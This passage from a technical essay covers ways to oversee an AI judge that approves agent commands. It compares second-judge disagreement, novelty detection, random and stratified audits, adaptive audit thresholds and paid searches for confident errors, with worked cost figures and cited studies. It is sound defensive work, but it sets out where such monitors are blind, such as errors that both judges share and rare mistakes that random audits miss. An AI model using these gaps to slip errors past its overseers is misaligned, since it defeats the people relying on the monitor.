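A cheap second judge can check every accepted verdict directly. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model doesn't write anything. It processes the question and the answer once and gives a probability for each token of the answer. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is

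exp(−average of log p over the answer's tokens).

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. If the answer is a single verdict label, the perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability that the second judge gives to the first judge's verdict, so ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by p.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the average error-ranking score was 0.73 with this measure and 0.59 with the first model's own uncertainty. For OLMo-7B, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90 when Qwen2.5-7B checked its answers. The size of the ability gap between the two models made no clear difference on MMLU, so a checker may not have to be much stronger than the model it checks. But using a second model didn't always help. On trivia questions with a supporting text, the score for Llama-3-8B's errors was 0.89 with its own perplexity and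 0.77 with Qwen2.5-7B's surprise. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

The second judge has to be a different model, because asking the same one again mostly repeats its mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the work of 53 students who each ran models 50 times per question. On hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Although the students each wrote their own prompts, on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it.

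Suppose a second judge checks the 7,500 verdicts that Judge A accepted, of which 200 are wrong, and wrongly disputes 219 (3%) of the 7,300 correct ones. If it repeats half of the 200 errors, it flags the other 100, so a person who reviews all 319 flagged cases finds an error in 31% of them. This is almost as high as the 32% among Judge A's low-confidence cases. But in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the language models repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors. At that rate, the second judge would flag only 8 real errors, and the reviewer would find an error in only 4% of the flagged cases.

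That experiment suggests that operators shouldn't choose a second judge by its design. JEV's errors differed less from the other judges' than one might expect, given that it writes no reasoning and they do. Before relying on a candidate, an operator should measure how often it repeats the first judge's confident errors. Even a good candidate won't reveal errors that both judges make, because nobody reviews the cases where they agree.

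### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty score measures how much a case differs from past cases, without using the judge's verdict. It can therefore catch an error that every available model makes, as long as the input looks new. It misses errors on inputs that look ordinary, and it also flags unusual inputs that the judge handles correctly.

A novelty score can make selection worse when the inputs haven't changed, as in Gogulapati's experiment on clean images. The novelty score, a distance, scored 0.82 at ranking errors when used alone, compared with 0.92 for plain confidence. Adding distance to two confidence scores lowered the ranking score to 0.88. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit, the system could accept 84.8% of test images using only the spread of the probabilities and 80.6% using all three signals.

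After a change in the inputs, the same kind of score could be far more useful. In the earlier example, a tenth of Judge A's cases were new after the change, and it accepted 900 of them, including 450 errors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector flags 80% of the new cases and 5% of the familiar ones. It would then flag 720 accepted verdicts on new cases, with 360 errors, and about 338 on familiar cases, with 9 errors, so 35% of the flagged verdicts would be wrong. Before the change, it would have flagged 375 accepted verdicts with about 10 errors, which is no better than picking at random. A detector can easily recognise a new tool by its name, but it may miss a new kind of persuasive wrong answer that looks much like the old right ones.

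### Auditing accepted verdicts at random

A random audit can find errors without a theory of where they are. A person who checks 300 randomly chosen accepted verdicts should find about 8 errors before the change in inputs (2.7%) and 25 after it (8.2%). If the operator raises an alarm at 15 or more errors, fewer than 2% of samples taken before the change would cause a false alarm, and fewer than 2% of those taken after it would miss the change. The change was less clear in the figures from escalated cases.

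At the earlier costs of 2 per review and 100 per error, 300 audits cost 600. If nothing has changed and the audits come early enough to undo the mistakes, they save 800. If the change has happened, it costs 43,000 in accepted errors for every 10,000 cases until somebody notices it.

Rare errors take many more audits to find. If 1 in 1,000 accepted verdicts is wrong, the earlier binomial bound implies that the operator needs about 3,000 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The operator would find three on average, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate the error rate well.

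The auditor's own mistakes matter more as the judge's errors get rarer. An auditor who wrongly marks 1% of correct verdicts as errors adds about 3 false errors to the 8 real ones in the sample of 300. In 3,000 audits at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, they would report about 30 false errors and 3 real ones. Someone would have to recheck each reported error. Rechecking can't recover errors that the auditor missed, so the auditor should not be prone to the same mistakes as the judge or see its verdict first. Some cases allow a better test than opinion, such as running a command on a copy of the system.

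#### Sampling by stakes

An operator who cares most about a few dangerous kinds of case can audit those more often. Suppose that 500 of the 7,500 accepted verdicts concern commands that delete or send data, and 60 of these are wrong. The other 7,000 are routine, with 140 errors. A plain random sample of 300 would include about 20 of the dangerous commands. In a *stratified* sample, the operator decides how many to draw from each group:

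| | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 500 | 200 | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Routine commands | 7,000 | 100 | 2 | 70 | 140 |
| All | 7,500 | 300 | 26 | | 200 |

The raw error rate in the sample is 26 out of 300, or 8.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2.7%. To correct this, the operator counts each error as 1 divided by the probability that its case was selected for audit. A dangerous command had a 200/500 chance of selection, so each error found among those commands counts as 2.5. The resulting Horvitz–Thompson estimate is right on average as long as every case had some chance of selection and the operator recorded that chance.

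The correction makes the estimated total less precise, because one more or one fewer error among the 100 routine commands changes it by 70. The estimate of all 200 confident errors is typically off by about 98, compared with 68 for a plain random sample of the same size. But the estimate for dangerous commands improves, and is typically off by 9 instead of 36.

The US Internal Revenue Service has a similar problem, because it wants to find tax returns that understate what people owe and also to estimate the total shortfall. It audits about 15,000 returns a year at random for the estimate, and selects others by risk to recover unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They used records from 2006 to 2014 and allowed 600 audits a year from more than 10,000 returns.

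| How the audits were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted shortfall | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with a random tenth | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, with higher odds for riskier returns | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| At random, with equal odds | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The two methods at the top estimated the shortfall with a model trained on the audits, and the others corrected for the odds of selection or needed no correction. Purely targeted audits collected the most, though not significantly more than the next two methods. Their estimate was badly biased. Sampling by risk removed the bias, but its estimates varied twice as much as those from sampling with equal odds. This suggests that the operator of an AI monitor can aim most audits at likely errors and still estimate the error rate, as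 long as every selection is random, even if the odds differ. The estimate will be noisy, so the operator may want a minimum audit rate for the cases that look safest.

#### Adjusting the threshold from audits

Audit results can also move the threshold while the system runs. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, designed a method that sends every uncertain answer to a strong verifier and also checks accepted answers with a small probability q. The operator sets a target α for the share of wrong answers that the system accepts. When a check finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold moves by

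step × (a − α) / q,

where a is 1 if the answer's score was high enough for acceptance and 0 if not, and q is 1 for uncertain answers. With α = 0.15 and q = 0.05, a wrong answer in the accepted range raises the threshold by 17 steps, because it stands for 20 like it. A wrong answer in the uncertain range lowers it by 0.15 steps. If q were 0, confident errors could never raise the threshold, and the system would have no way to discover that it was accepting too much.

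In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% when the strong verifier checked every step, 43.1% with the method, and 33.6% with the weak verifier alone. The method reduced the strong verifier's checks from 5.32 to 2.87 per puzzle. Its guarantee requires no assumptions about the inputs, so it holds under distribution shift, but it is loose when audits are rare. With q = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the largest term in the error bound is 42 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and still 4 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the actual error rates settled close to their targets much sooner. Like the earlier bounds on accepted errors, the guarantee covers only an average over all cases.

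### Searching for confident mistakes

Random audits are impractical when the errors that matter are very rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. So the researchers paid online workers to find pages that the classifier got wrong.

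At first, workers had to wait for other people to confirm a mistake, so they couldn't learn what worked. When the system began to show the classifier's answer at once, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The final version gave separate tasks for the two kinds of mistake and paid up to 50 cents per page, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

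The researchers compared the workers' search with a standard check, in which people inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' pages were errors, compared with 9% in the standard check. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. A new model trained on some of the errors that workers found could recognise others, so these errors had something in common. The new model did poorly on the errors from the standard check, which were mostly borderline cases.

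*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to choose which confident predictions a person should check. The algorithm groups predictions with similar features and confidence, and the person checks one from each group. It then repeatedly picks the group with the highest average value from checks so far plus a bonus, which is larger for groups with few checks. The bonus prevents one unlucky draw from ruling out a group.

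In the main experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it learned to tell them apart by colour. The algorithm soon concentrated on white and brown dogs, which the classifier confidently called cats, and checked few white cats. It found errors more efficiently than picking cases at random, picking the least confident of the accepted cases, or picking the pictures furthest from the training data. But the researchers had created these errors by removing whole groups from the training set, so they were bound to cluster. If confident errors are scattered, or if the available features don't distinguish them, no such search can beat random choice.

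Later work combined the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning simple rules that describe when a model is confident, then challenging workers with each rule. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading image classifiers got wrong. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) searched for confident errors in models that predict which students will pass online courses, and found that they were a serious problem. Anthropic's paid attacks on its safety classifiers, described in the previous section, apply the same idea to language models.

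This kind of search can't estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how likely a worker was to find each mistake. But the operator can use the results to decide which kinds of case to group separately, then audit random cases from each group to estimate how often the mistake occurs in use.

### Splitting the review budget

Suppose reviewers can handle 2,500 of every 10,000 cases, which is just enough to cover Judge A's low-confidence verdicts. Reviewing any other cases would leave some of those verdicts unreviewed. The table uses the rates assumed above to compare the expected number of errors per 100 reviews, assuming that the reviewer is perfect and that the second judge repeats errors on new cases as often as on old ones.

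| Cases chosen for review | Before the change in inputs | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 32 | 33 |
| Disputed by a second judge that repeats half of the confident errors | 31 | 60 |
| Disputed by a second judge that repeats 96% of them | 4 | 11 |
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 3 | 35 |
| Accepted verdicts at random | 3 | 8 |

If the aim is only to correct errors, reviewers should start with the group that has the highest yield. That would leave no time for random audits, but without them the operator can't learn which column of the table applies. Random audits are useful for detecting when that column changes, so their value depends on how often changes happen and how long they would otherwise last.

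A rough calculation gives the size of the audit. Moving one review from a low-confidence case to a random audit loses 0.32 corrections and gains 0.027, a net loss of about 29.3 in cost. Suppose the operator needs 300 audits after a change to notice it and can then repair the damage completely. With A audits per 10,000 cases, noticing takes 300/A batches of 10,000, and each batch costs 43,000 in extra errors. If r is the chance of such a change in any one batch, the expected cost per batch is

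29.3 × A + r × (300/A) × 43,000,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

A = √(r × 300 × 43,000 / 29.3).

| Such a change happens once in | Audits per 10,000 cases | Share of the review budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 210 | 8% |
| 50 batches | 94 | 4% |
| 500 batches | 30 | 1% |

Because of the square root, the answer isn't very sensitive to r. An operator who underestimates the frequency of changes by a factor of four does half as many audits as they should. A smaller or more harmful change needs a different calculation. A change that affects only a rare kind of command might never show up in 94 random audits, which is a reason to choose part of the sample by stakes.

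The Judge A example probably overstates how many corrections are lost by moving reviews to random audits. All of Judge A's low-confidence verdicts have the same confidence, so each one left unreviewed loses 0.32 corrections on average. A real judge's confidence varies, and the operator would stop reviewing the cases just below the threshold, where errors are less common. If only 5% of those verdicts are wrong, moving 100 reviews to random audits loses a net 2.3 corrections instead of 29.3. With a change once in 50 batches, the best number of audits then rises from 94 to about 335, or 13% of the budget.
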